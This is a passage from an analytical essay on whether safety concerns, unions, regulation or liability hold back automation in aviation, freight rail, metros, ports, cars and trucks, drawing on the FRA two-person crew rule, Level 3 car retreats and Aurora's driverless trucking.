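New technology also complicates the safety standard. EASA asks for safety equal to today's two-pilot flights. If smart cockpits make those flights safer, removing a pilot could meet today's standard and still lead to more accidents than keeping both pilots. The unions want every change to improve on current safety, so the test would become harder to pass as cockpits improve.

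### Whether a cheaper option really existed

No airline has been able to buy an airliner that regulators would let one pilot fly from take-off to landing. Airbus demonstrated automatic taxiing, take-off and landing in 2020, but that is far short of handling any emergency while the only pilot is unconscious. Airliners still have two pilots mainly because the technology needed to fly safely with one is not ready.

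Solo cruising came closer to adoption. AviTrader reports that an official considered the A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, suitable for it. Manufacturers and at least one airline planned around it, and EASA set a date for a decision. But the monitoring systems it depended on were unfinished, and it would save money only if pilots worked longer hours, which regulators had not offered to allow. Solo cruising was a serious prospect but was not yet available, so airlines had not declined a cheaper product.

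The case therefore only partly meets the test of a real alternative, and it meets the test of a cost gap only if working hours change. The available safety evidence favoured two pilots. The restraint has so far lasted through a few years of lobbying for an unfinished system. It has not yet been tested against a manufacturer with a working monitor and good data from two-pilot flights, and airlines that could use a third fewer pilots on long routes.

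## Trains and ports: whether restraint rests on evidence or on organised labour

The US rule on freight train crews contains an equivalence test much like EASA's. Since June 2024, railroads have had to put at least two people on most trains unless they can show that one would be at least as safe. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which wrote the rule, had no accident figures showing that a second person makes a train safer, and it had dropped a similar proposal in 2019 for that reason. Railway unions campaigned for the rule, which protects their members' jobs even if it doesn't improve safety.

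### How train crews shrank

Better technology let railroads cut the average crew from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the judgment that upheld the rule. The locomotive engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, tracks the cars, talks to dispatchers and handles mechanical trouble. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size during those decades, but the largest railroads still kept two people on every main-line train, largely because their union agreements required it.

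In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew ran away and derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the accident. Later that year, at Casselton in North Dakota, another oil train hit a derailed grain train, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting out of control. Those trains had crews of two and three, so the collision showed that extra crew members can help after an accident, but not that they can prevent one.

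The FRA cited both accidents when it proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. Over the next ten years, two agency leaderships and two courts considered the proposal and its successor, always with the same gap in the evidence:

| Year | Decision | How the decision-makers treated the missing accident data |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The FRA proposes a two-person minimum | It admits having no conclusive data and relies on the two accidents and six research reports |
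| 2019 | The FRA withdraws the proposal | Nothing shows that one-person crews are less safe, so no rule is needed |
| 2021 | The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancels the withdrawal | The lack of data cannot justify stopping states from setting their own minimums |
| 2024 | The FRA adopts a two-person rule | Signs of growing risk justify caution before the data exist |
| 2026 | The Eleventh Circuit upholds the rule, 2–1 | A safety agency needs reasonable grounds, not statistics |

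FreightWaves reports in *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* that in 2019 the FRA's administrator, Ron Batory, gave more weight to a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman than to the public comments. The study found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer, but the railroads' trade body, the Association of American Railroads, had commissioned it. Five years later, the FRA asked the railroads for evidence that one person was enough. This moved the burden of proof from supporters of the two-person crew rule to its opponents, and the result changed with it.

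### What the FRA relied on

The agency gave four grounds for acting in 2024:

- Freight trains had grown longer, to nearly three miles in some cases, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.
- Six research reports, most of which the FRA had sponsored, described how engineers and conductors share mental work and correct each other.
- Positive Train Control, a system that stops trains automatically to prevent collisions and speeding, had only recently become compulsory and sometimes failed. The FRA listed eight safety functions of a conductor that it does not perform.
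- Workers described accidents that a second person had prevented. A former engineer said his horn and bell had failed to move a young child off the track, so the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and waved the child away.

The rise in human error is weak support for the rule. All main-line trains of the largest railroads had at least two people aboard, so most of the increase must have occurred with the crew size that the FRA wanted to preserve. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, objected that the agency had not linked these accidents to crew size. She also found that some of its supposedly new evidence was old. The figures on train length ended in 2017, and the concern about new technology came from a 2009 report that the FRA had already considered and found insufficient in 2019.

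The testimony is better evidence because it identifies jobs that no equipment on these trains can do, such as walking back to set a hand brake or uncoupling cars so that an ambulance can get through a blocked crossing. In terms of the earlier test for supervisors, it shows that c, the share of dangerous mistakes a second person catches, is above zero, but not how large c is or how often two people distract each other.

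Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that this was enough. She reasoned that major railway accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and that an agency required to wait for statistical certainty would have to let many of them happen first. She added that the railroads had offered no evidence that a second crew member makes trains more dangerous or has no effect. Branch thought the agency was speculating, and faulted it for reversing its 2019 findings without explaining why the same research now supported the opposite conclusion. The majority answered that the FRA did not have to explain abandoning its 2019 policy, because a court had cancelled the order that set it. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls this an interesting question of law.

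The judges were deciding whether the FRA had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that it was right. Their ruling therefore leaves Δp, the added risk of an accident with a one-person crew, as uncertain as it was in 2016.

### A route to one-person trains

The rule allows some one-person crews. Small and regional railroads can use them on trains without hazardous materials if they notify the FRA and meet some safety conditions. Those that had already carried hazardous materials with one person for at least two years may continue. The largest railroads, and small ones that want to start carrying hazardous materials this way, need the FRA's approval. They must submit a detailed risk assessment, go through 60 days of public comment and satisfy the agency that the operation is "as safe or safer" than with two people.

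The railroads told the court that this standard was practically impossible to meet, which the majority called speculation. An early test is the First Coast Railroad, a small railroad that applied in May 2025 to run one-person trains on two of its lines. The FRA's rule sets a normal deadline of 120 days for a decision, but the agency did not publish the application for comment until April 2026, in *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations*. That eleven-month wait gives the railroads' complaint some support, although a delay doesn't show that the FRA will refuse the application.

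### A saving that nobody counted

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost railroads $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for applications, risk assessments and alerters (devices that stop a train if its engineer stops responding). It left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have removed. The majority accepted the omission because a railroad could avoid that expense by winning approval for one-person trains. Branch replied that a railroad must pay the second person unless and until it wins approval. At the hearing, the FRA's lawyer had said the agency expected two people to remain the general rule.

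The 2016 proposal included wages, which the FRA estimated at a net $2.01 million over ten years. Before the 7% discount, that is about $290,000 a year, enough to employ two or three conductors. The largest railroads employ thousands, so this can't be what they would save by switching to one-person crews. There is no official estimate of the difference in cost, but Union Pacific and BNSF, two of the largest railroads, joined the case against the rule, which suggests they expected substantial savings.

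None of the largest railroads can run one-person main-line trains without approval, so none can undercut the others by removing its conductors. But the approval rule does not cover trucking companies. Automated trucks could gain an advantage in labour costs, according to a study the Association of American Railroads submitted in 2022. If freight moves to driverless trucks, railroads will have a stronger case for smaller crews, and some conductors will lose their jobs even with the rule in place.

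### Why the politics changed

About 13,500 people and organisations commented on the 2022 proposal, and more than 98.5% of the comments supported it. This is weak evidence about safety and not much better evidence about public opinion, since people choose whether to comment and unions can encourage their members to do so. Reuters connects the rule with organised labour's campaign and with the scrutiny of railways after a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, that spilled toxic chemicals. But the comment period ended before that derailment, and the train had three people aboard.

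Donald Trump's first administration withdrew the original proposal, and his second defended its successor in court. SMART-TD (2025), which represents conductors and other train workers, described its lawyer arguing alongside the Justice Department's. The FRA's deputy administrator said the agency was trying at the time to cut ten regulations for every new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). In May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54–11 to add a rail safety measure with a two-person mandate to a transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for the midterm elections. The accident data had barely improved since 2019, so rail workers' political value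 more likely explains the change.

Critics treat this as proof that safety was a pretext. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, writes in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the FRA issued the rule "under the guise of safety". The unions' next demand lends this view some support. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor, not merely two people. Certification may ensure that the second person is competent, but the requirement would also reserve the job for conductors, even if someone else could do the safety work equally well.

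### What a crew rule has to do with autonomy

Crew size is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Removing the conductor does not by itself transfer any decisions to a machine, because the engineer still drives. Positive Train Control can override the engineer and stop the train with or without a conductor aboard. The crew-size rule also exempts trains that a person drives by remote control.

A two-person crew rule affects autonomy mostly by weakening the financial case for it. If two people have to ride on a train anyway, a computer that could drive it saves no wages. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration similarly warned that such a rule would hold back automation that could reduce human error. The rule could therefore delay automation that makes trains safer as easily as automation that makes them more dangerous.

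Heavy freight trains can run without drivers, as they do in Australia. In 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto began sending iron ore from the Pilbara, in Western Australia, to the coast on trains with nobody aboard. By mid-2019 these trains ran across its whole network of about 1,700 km, monitored from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Each train had previously needed one driver and had to stop on the way to change drivers, so automation saved time as well as wages, as Gwern's argument about delay predicts. But the project cost about $940 million, well above its original budget, and finished several years late.

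Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track and the trains, and its line crosses thinly populated country and carries no passenger services. US freight railroads share many routes with passenger trains and have more than 200,000 level crossings. The Pilbara trains therefore show that driverless operation is possible on some railways, but only suggest that it could become possible on American ones. They are also not faultless, as one ran into broken-down wagons on the line in May 2024. Nobody was hurt, partly because the cab was empty.

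### Driverless metros

Metros are easier to automate than freight railways because they run on enclosed tracks with similar trains and fixed stops. Engineers sort them into grades of automation:

- Grade 1: a driver runs the train, and equipment stops it if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal.
- Grade 2: a computer drives between stations, while a person in the cab usually controls the doors, starts the train and handles emergencies.
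- Grade 3: nobody needs to sit in the cab, but an attendant on the train works the doors and can take over.
- Grade 4: the train needs no staff aboard.

Grade 4 lines have carried passengers since the 1980s, and cities in Europe, Asia, Canada, Australia, South America and the Middle East now have them. Almost every US transit system still requires an operator on board, as McMurray (2026) reports in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. The exceptions are mostly small, such as airport shuttles, the Las Vegas monorail and elevated lines in Miami and Detroit. The largest is Honolulu's Skyline, which opened in 2023 and will be 19 miles long when complete.

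Vance Tsuda, Skyline's project director, told McMurray that automation had caused no crashes or injuries there. He considers full automation safer than mixing computer and human control, because a person may clear a train to leave without noticing an open door. His argument fits Bainbridge's account of bored supervisors, but three years on one line is too little to confirm it, because serious metro accidents are so rare that a line with drivers might well have had none either.

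Accidents elsewhere do not clearly show whether trains are safer with or without a driver. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off in the wrong direction, hit the end of the track and injured more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur two years later, an employee manually driving an empty train hit an automated train full of passengers, and more than 200 people were hurt.

The worst US example is the collision that killed nine people near Fort Totten station in Washington in 2009. Federal investigators blamed poor maintenance of the automatic signalling that keeps trains apart. The operator aboard the moving train braked too late. Metro, the city's transit system, then switched off a separate system that drove its trains between stations, and restored it only in 2024 and 2025. Randy Clarke, Metro's chief executive, says this system had nothing to do with the crash. Metro therefore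 ran its trains with less automation for some fifteen years because of a failure in a different system. The decision may have reassured passengers, but it did not address the cause of the crash.

Metro's board supports a plan to upgrade its Red Line for nearly $1 billion, which could allow trains to run without a worker in the cab as early as 2033. Los Angeles is planning an automated line under the Santa Monica Mountains, though an existing subway through the same range has drivers. The new line would run shorter trains more often. If every train needed a driver, replacing one long train with two short ones would double the number of drivers, so frequent service is much cheaper without them.

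Converting an old line is harder to justify financially. If Washington paid 4% interest on $1 billion, the interest alone would be $40 million a year. That would cover 320 operators, assuming each costs $125,000 a year in wages and benefits, and the city would still have to repay the principal. Clarke also expects to keep workers for maintenance and emergencies. However, the money would also pay for barriers that keep passengers off the track. Those barriers could save lives even if every train kept its operator, so a fall in deaths after 2033 would not by itself show that computers drive better than people.

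Union resistance is another reason for keeping operators. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that unions had fought off automation in New York and elsewhere. He called automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen", because passengers on a stranded train would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. A transit agency can answer that objection, for instance by cutting the power remotely and keeping staff at stations. Samuelsen also represents workers whose jobs are at stake.

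Public ownership matters too. David King, who studies urban planning at Arizona State University, argues that people tolerate failures by private companies that they would not accept from government. A metro also has no rival metro on the same route, so the expense of employing train operators does not drive it out of business. Cars and buses compete for its passengers, but public subsidies usually make up for lost fares. The fact that US metros still employ train operators is therefore weak evidence against the view that competition ends restraint.

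### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers at container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts have restricted automation without a safety regulator's involvement. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, negotiated a contract with port employers that lasts until 30 September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without people. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes only with agreed job protections.

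Automation was certainly a real alternative. Rotterdam has had an automated container terminal since 1993, and Los Angeles and Long Beach have them too, because the separate West Coast union accepted automation in its 2008 contract. How much money automation saves is less certain. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut operating expenses by 15% to 35%, but that their productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. Converting a terminal is also expensive.

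Protecting jobs seems to be the main reason for the ban. In June 2024 the union called off talks because a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without a dockworker. In October its members went on strike for three days over pay and automation, and they later ratified a contract that raises wages by 62% over six years. The gate poses little danger to anyone, and safety arguments could even favour automation, since heavy machines injure dockworkers and automation can remove people from the yard. The contract is an example of workers stopping automation, but it doesn't count as an industry holding back for safety because the evidence doesn't favour the less autonomous system.

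The port case is still useful evidence about how restraint survives. If only one terminal kept its dockworkers, it could lose business to an automated neighbour, as in Schelling's helmet problem. A single contract for the whole coast removes that risk, because none of the employers it covers can automate fully before the rest. Shippers could send goods through Los Angeles instead, but hauling a container across the continent can cost more than automation saves. The contract covers roughly the area in which ports compete, which helps to explain why employers could accept it.

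### How unions hold automation back

In the decision rule, a union adds to k, the costs of switching other than liability. A strike can cost a port or railroad far more than any fine, and the threat of one may be enough to deter a company from switching. Unions also persuade politicians to impose rules, as they did with train crews, and they keep doing so after the public has forgotten the accident that first drew attention. Workers whose livelihoods depend on a rule have a strong reason to notice attempts to weaken it, whereas many other supporters of safety rules have little money and no personal stake.

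The same interest makes workers willing to give up their jobs for enough money. Suppose a conductor costs a railroad $120,000 a year and could earn $70,000 elsewhere. Ignoring benefits, the conductor loses $50,000 a year by leaving. If the railroad pays $60,000 a year in compensation, it still saves $60,000, and the conductor is $10,000 better off. People who live beside the track bear part of any added risk but take no part in the negotiations.

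Railroads obtained some earlier crew reductions by sharing the savings with the workers who remained. Paris converted its oldest metro line to driverless trains by the end of 2012 and moved the drivers to other work. If better machines increase a firm's savings while workers' losses stay about the same, there are more bargains that both sides could accept. The competition view therefore applies to union restraint too, though firms may have to share what they gain. A statute is harder to trade away than a contract, because workers can't waive it for money. Both railway unions want a statute. SMART-TD's *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum* gives another reason for one, which is that an agency can reverse its own regulations.

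A mixed motive also makes a union's opposition a poor guide to danger. A union might, for example, oppose removing a job 95% of the time if the change were dangerous and 90% of the time if it were harmless. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of danger only from 50% to about 51% if the union objected, but lower it to about 33% if the union supported the change. Claims by railroads that one person is enough are similarly weak evidence, because the railroads would gain from the change even if it were somewhat more dangerous.

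Workers' interest in keeping their jobs doesn't make their factual claims false. Conductors and pilots see near misses that never enter an accident database, and they may be the first to know that a new system fails in snow or in a tunnel. These observations can be checked, even if the workers could be expected to oppose automation anyway.

Restraint backed by workers is likely to last longer than restraint that depends on public concern alone, at least until an employer offers workers enough to give it up. But it is less likely to target the machines that are actually unsafe. The train crew rule handles this better than the dockworkers' contract, because it lets a railroad cut a crew member if it proves the change is safe. The contract has no such exception, so an employer with a demonstrably safer automated terminal has to wait for the next negotiation.

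### Separating safety from jobs

Guaranteeing equally good work to everyone affected would help to show whether a union opposes automation mainly to protect jobs or safety. If the union then dropped its objections, jobs were probably its main concern. If it still objected, and could name the emergencies that nobody would handle, its safety argument would deserve more weight. It would also help to know the union's position on safety equipment that threatens no jobs, and how it responds when a machine does one of its members' tasks better.

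Accident records could settle more of the dispute over train crew size. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, asked the FRA to record how many crew members were in the controlling cab when an accident happened. The FRA already recorded how many were on the train. Researchers would also need the miles covered by one-person and two-person trains, broken down by track, speed, length and cargo. Otherwise, short trains on quiet branch lines would make one-person crews look safer than they are.

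Even then, researchers would have to wait for about 240 accidents on one-person trains, and many more on comparable two-person trains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in accident rates at the usual 95% confidence level. Minor derailments might be common enough to reach that number, but disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic never will be, so judging the risk of such disasters will still depend on simulations and on examining what a second person does in an emergency.

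Under its rule, the FRA collects only part of this evidence. Railroads that win special approval must file yearly safety reports on their one-person trains. Small railroads that were already running such trains have the most experience with them, but they can continue after giving notice, without filing those reports.

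## Cars and trucks: whether liability holds firms back without a ban

German law lets carmakers sell cars whose drivers can watch a film in a traffic jam, and Texas law lets companies run trucks on the highway with nobody aboard. Some firms have backed away from these products even though they were legal. A common explanation is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because a company that takes over the driving may also become responsible for crashes. If liability were enough to keep people in control, safety would not depend on crew rules like those the railway unions fought for.

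### Who watches the road and who pays

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ chiefly in whether a person has to watch the road:

| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road | Who answers for a crash while the system drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver, all the time | Usually the driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Nobody, until the car asks the driver to take over | Largely the maker, depending on the country |
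| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nobody | The maker or operator |

Drivers using Level 2 systems must be ready to take control at any moment and remain liable, as AutoMuse's *Audi can't upgrade A8 to Level 3 autonomous driving* explains. At Level 3, according to Motor Authority, drivers in Europe would not have to monitor the road and would no longer be liable. Carmakers advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", unofficial names for systems that do more of the driving but still require the driver to watch the road.

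The levels are engineering categories, and who pays for a crash depends on each country's law. In Germany an injured person can claim from the car owner's insurer at any level, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker. Makers can be liable even at Level 2. In 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system.

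### When liability favours the more dangerous system

The decision rule set out earlier assumed that a firm pays the same share of the harm before and after it switches. Between Level 2 and Level 3 the share itself changes. Let p₂ and p₃ be the yearly probability of a crash while each system is driving, λ₂ and λ₃ the maker's share of the harm, and H the cost of a crash. Switching to Level 3 then changes the maker's expected liability by

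(λ₃·p₃ − λ₂·p₂)·H

Suppose a crash costs $100,000, a Level 2 car has a 0.2% chance of one each year, and Level 3 would halve that chance. Suppose also that the maker pays a tenth of the harm at Level 2 and all of it at Level 3. Moving to Level 3 would then cut expected harm from $200 to $100 per car each year but raise the maker's expected bill from $20 to $100. The maker's bill would rise unless Level 3 had at most a tenth as many crashes as Level 2. In this example, liability discourages the safer product, and a company that responds by keeping a human in charge does not make anyone safer.

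The buyer could solve this problem by paying the maker more, if insurance premiums fell enough. The driver's share of the harm, which an insurer normally covers, falls from $180 to nothing. If the insurer cut the premium by that much, the maker could charge between $80 and $180 a year more, and both maker and buyer would gain. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new system has no claims history. Early buyers might have to cover the maker's liability without a matching discount on their insurance.

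Verdicts like the one against Tesla also reduce the distortion, by making makers pay more for Level 2 crashes. With λ₂ at one-third, the maker's Level 2 bill in the example would be about $67, and switching would add only $33. Makers would also have more reason to check that their Level 2 drivers are paying attention. Google's early trial suggested that many drivers would not be, yet the law usually leaves the blame with them.

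### Audi's system that no one could switch on

Audi tried to be the first carmaker to sell Level 3 automation. In 2017 it launched the A8 saloon with the hardware for Traffic Jam Pilot, which would have driven at up to 60 km/h on motorways separated from oncoming traffic while the driver read or streamed a film. Audi kept the feature inactive while it waited for governments to allow it, then abandoned it in April 2020, according to *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (Automotive News Europe, 2020).

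In *Audi A8 won't bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (2020), Audi's development chief, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, linked the difficulty of getting approval to the transfer of liability from driver to manufacturer. But Audi had already committed to accepting that liability, according to SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship*. It still lacked regulatory approval. Germany had passed a law in 2017 that let drivers hand over control, but international regulators in Geneva had not agreed on how to approve such a system. Audi told Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020) that it could not get approval for a production car anywhere in the world. The A8 was also due for a facelift the following year, which left little time to sell the feature.

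The hardware was also expensive. Electrek describes a teardown of the A8 that found four processors awkwardly pieced together, with semiconductors making up 60% of the system's cost.

In June 2020, two months after Audi gave up, the Geneva regulators adopted a rule for Level 3 systems in slow traffic. Mercedes and BMW later began selling such systems in Germany. As of early 2026 they were still the only companies doing so, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, so the lack of approval was probably not the only thing keeping Audi out. But Audi had no permission to sell its product when it gave it up in 2020, so the decision is poor evidence of restraint.

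### Mercedes and BMW go back to Level 2

Mercedes and BMW are better test cases because they had permission, accepted the liability that came with it, and still withdrew.

The US version of Mercedes's system, Drive Pilot, worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. It also worked only in heavy traffic, in daylight and on particular freeways (Fortune, 2024). It went on sale in December 2023, and by the following April the California authorities had recorded one sale. Buyers needed the right hardware and had to pay $2,500 a year, according to InsideEVs.

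Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026. Its representatives told WardsAuto that the company had reassessed the feature's value to customers and US regulation, which required it to certify Level 3 state by state. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2++ system that changes lanes and drives through city traffic under the driver's supervision.

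BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached German customers in March 2024. BMWBlog reports that it worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in rain, in construction zones, at toll plazas or below 3°C. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series facelift of April 2026. In March 2026, Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand was not strong enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged (S&P Global, 2026).

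The possible explanations for the three retreats compare as follows:

| | Audi, 2020 | Mercedes, 2026 | BMW, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Audi had agreed to accept it | Not among the reported reasons | Not among the reported reasons |
| Approval | Unavailable anywhere | State by state in the US | Available in Germany |
| Hardware | Four processors | Backup steering, braking and power | Lidar and powerful computers |
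| Conditions | Motorways, up to 60 km/h | Up to 40 mph in two US states; up to 95 km/h in Germany | Up to 60 km/h in good weather |
| Demand | Never on sale | Doubtful value to customers | Too weak for a profit |

A company's silence about liability proves little, since admitting to fear of lawsuits would suggest doubts about its product, so Mercedes's actions before it withdrew are better evidence. *The 2026 Mercedes S-Class Comes With Major Autonomous Driving Update* (Gallardo, 2025) reports that the company had raised Drive Pilot's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. A car at the higher speed carries two and a half times as much energy into a crash. In June 2025 Mercedes was still updating customers' cars so that the system would work in certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). A company mainly worried about liability would be unlikely to expand its exposure this way.

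### Whether Level 3 was ever the cheaper option

Unlike an airline that removes a pilot, a carmaker saves no salary by automating driving, because its customers drive their own cars. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 raises its costs, because the car needs its own backup for steering or brake failures instead of relying on the driver. Mercedes told WardsAuto that turning its new system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. For a carmaker, s in the decision rule is therefore what customers will pay for the extra autonomy minus the cost of providing it.

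Customers would not pay much for Level 3. BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option, while its newer Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, costs €1,450 in another model, according to BMWBlog. Level 3's narrow operating conditions made the higher price harder to justify. A US driver who spent 100 hours a year in traffic that suited Drive Pilot would have paid $25 per hour of use, and one who spent only 20 hours would have paid $125.

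Expected damages were probably smaller than these costs, on a rough estimate. At an average of 20 mph, 100 hours of driving a year covers 2,000 miles. If the car had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, the lower of the two human rates for San Francisco given earlier, and each cost the maker $100,000, its expected liability would be about $250 a year, a tenth of the subscription. The true figure could be much higher, because this estimate leaves out legal fees, recalls and the chance that one software fault could cause crashes in thousands of cars. Still, ordinary crashes alone would fall far short of making liability the largest cost.

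However, liability can also raise the other costs. A maker that has to pay for crashes has a reason to add a second braking system, avoid rain and keep the speed low, which makes the product more expensive or less useful. Weak demand would then be a result of liability. But a careful engineer would want backup brakes in a car that nobody is watching, regardless of who paid for crashes, and the 60 km/h limit began as a legal requirement.

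Carmakers therefore gave up no cost advantage by returning from Level 3 to Level 2, so the return doesn't count as holding back. It also fits the view that competition leads firms to adopt more autonomy when it is profitable. The companies are still interested in autonomy. Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes plans to use the car as a robotaxi through Uber. A robotaxi company can't blame a driver for a crash, but it saves the driver's wages. Waymo already operates this way, and its cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets.

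There is little evidence that the retreat made driving safer. MB.Drive Assist Pro does more than Drive Pilot did, in more complicated places, and relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. Too few people bought Level 3 for crash records to show which arrangement is safer. If 4,000 cars each drove 2,000 miles a year at Level 3, they would have only about ten injury crashes a year at the human rate used above.

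### How long a truck maker's veto lasted

Haulage companies could save on wages by removing drivers, a saving that private cars don't offer. Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving systems, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat around the start of May 2025, but put someone back within three weeks.

*Updating Our Driverless Operations*, by Aurora's chief executive (Urmson, 2025), says that PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts." Urmson said safety did not require this, citing 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. Aurora agreed to the request anyway, and an observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front.

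Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the software would remain responsible for all driving, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer would be able to intervene if needed. This might have helped if a prototype part had failed.

Aurora then found other trucks:

| Date | Event |
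|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Aurora announces that the observer will move to the driver's seat |
| Autumn 2025 | Aurora is buying trucks made by International Motors, to run without anyone in the cab from the second quarter of 2026 |
| 22 July 2026 | Aurora launches the International trucks, which need nobody in the cab |
| 28 July 2026 | PACCAR says it has no plans to take the driver out of its autonomous trucks |

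Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported the purchase about six months after PACCAR's request. Roush Industries, a contractor, fitted Aurora's equipment to the trucks, and the launch came three weeks after the end of the quarter it was planned for. PACCAR's veto lasted fourteen months, measured to when Aurora could again run a truck with no one in the cab.

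Drivers stayed longer in PACCAR's own trucks. Preston Feight, the company's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that it had no plans to remove the driver "at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Some of its Peterbilt trucks do run with no one aboard on private oilfield roads in Texas and New Mexico, using a system from Aurora's rival Kodiak. In Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), Urmson said that only a handful of Aurora's 25 working trucks were Internationals, though he expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year.

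PACCAR could delay Aurora because changing trucks takes time, but it could not stop Aurora from buying another make. Aurora would have had much more difficulty getting around a veto shared by every truck maker. It could also afford to wait. It had nearly $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of March 2026, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and was losing more than $200 million a quarter, mostly on research it would have needed anyway. A smaller company might have run out of money while waiting.

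The savings at stake are large. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora wants to charge hauliers that buy their own trucks more than $0.85 a mile for its driving system. Aurora says some of its trucks are already running at a rate of 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, one truck would bring in about $190,000 a year. PACCAR gets paid for the truck whether or not anyone sits in it, but it could face claims if one of its parts failed. That gives it good reason to be more cautious than its customer. However, PACCAR has not said that liability was its motive, and unfinished parts are reason enough on their own.

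Aurora's safety record cannot show whether the caution was justified. The company reported more than 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 with no collision that it attributed to its system. Aurora drove nearly all those miles after PACCAR's request, so "driverless" includes trips with someone in the driver's seat. By the earlier rule for trials without failures, the record rules out only rates above about eight such collisions per million miles.

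On the four tests, this is the best example of restraint on the roads. The alternative was real and would have saved money, and PACCAR gave a safety reason at the time, although Aurora disputed that reason. But the restraint ended for Aurora as soon as it had another truck ready, as the competition view predicts.

### Rules that required a human

California has relied on regulators more than on liability. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard every autonomous vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate such vehicles.

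After the vetoes, the department's own rules still kept driverless trucks off the state's roads by banning even tests. The department lifted that ban on 28 April 2026 and later issued the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The permits require a safety driver behind the wheel. They also bar the trucks from roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless those roads are on a direct route between destinations.

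A ban in one state mostly moved the work elsewhere. Both companies have offices in California, but Aurora began its commercial service in Texas. Once the rules changed, Aurora told shareholders that California would help it reach a coast-to-coast market. Its letter also quotes the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, saying that work had begun on a single national framework for autonomous vehicles. If such a framework overrode state rules, California could no longer set its own requirement for a driver.

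The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued on 5 August 2026 to have the new regulations repealed. Its California branch argues that the department failed to study the economic effects properly or give enough weight to the danger to other road users. As on the railways, the union's opposition combines concerns about safety and jobs. A win on procedural grounds would not show that trucks are safer with a driver.

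China has focused on the human supervisor's weaknesses. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when it approached a section of expressway closed for repairs. The car warned the driver, who took over, but it hit a barrier within seconds and three people died. The drivers in the Virginia Tech study mentioned earlier needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely.

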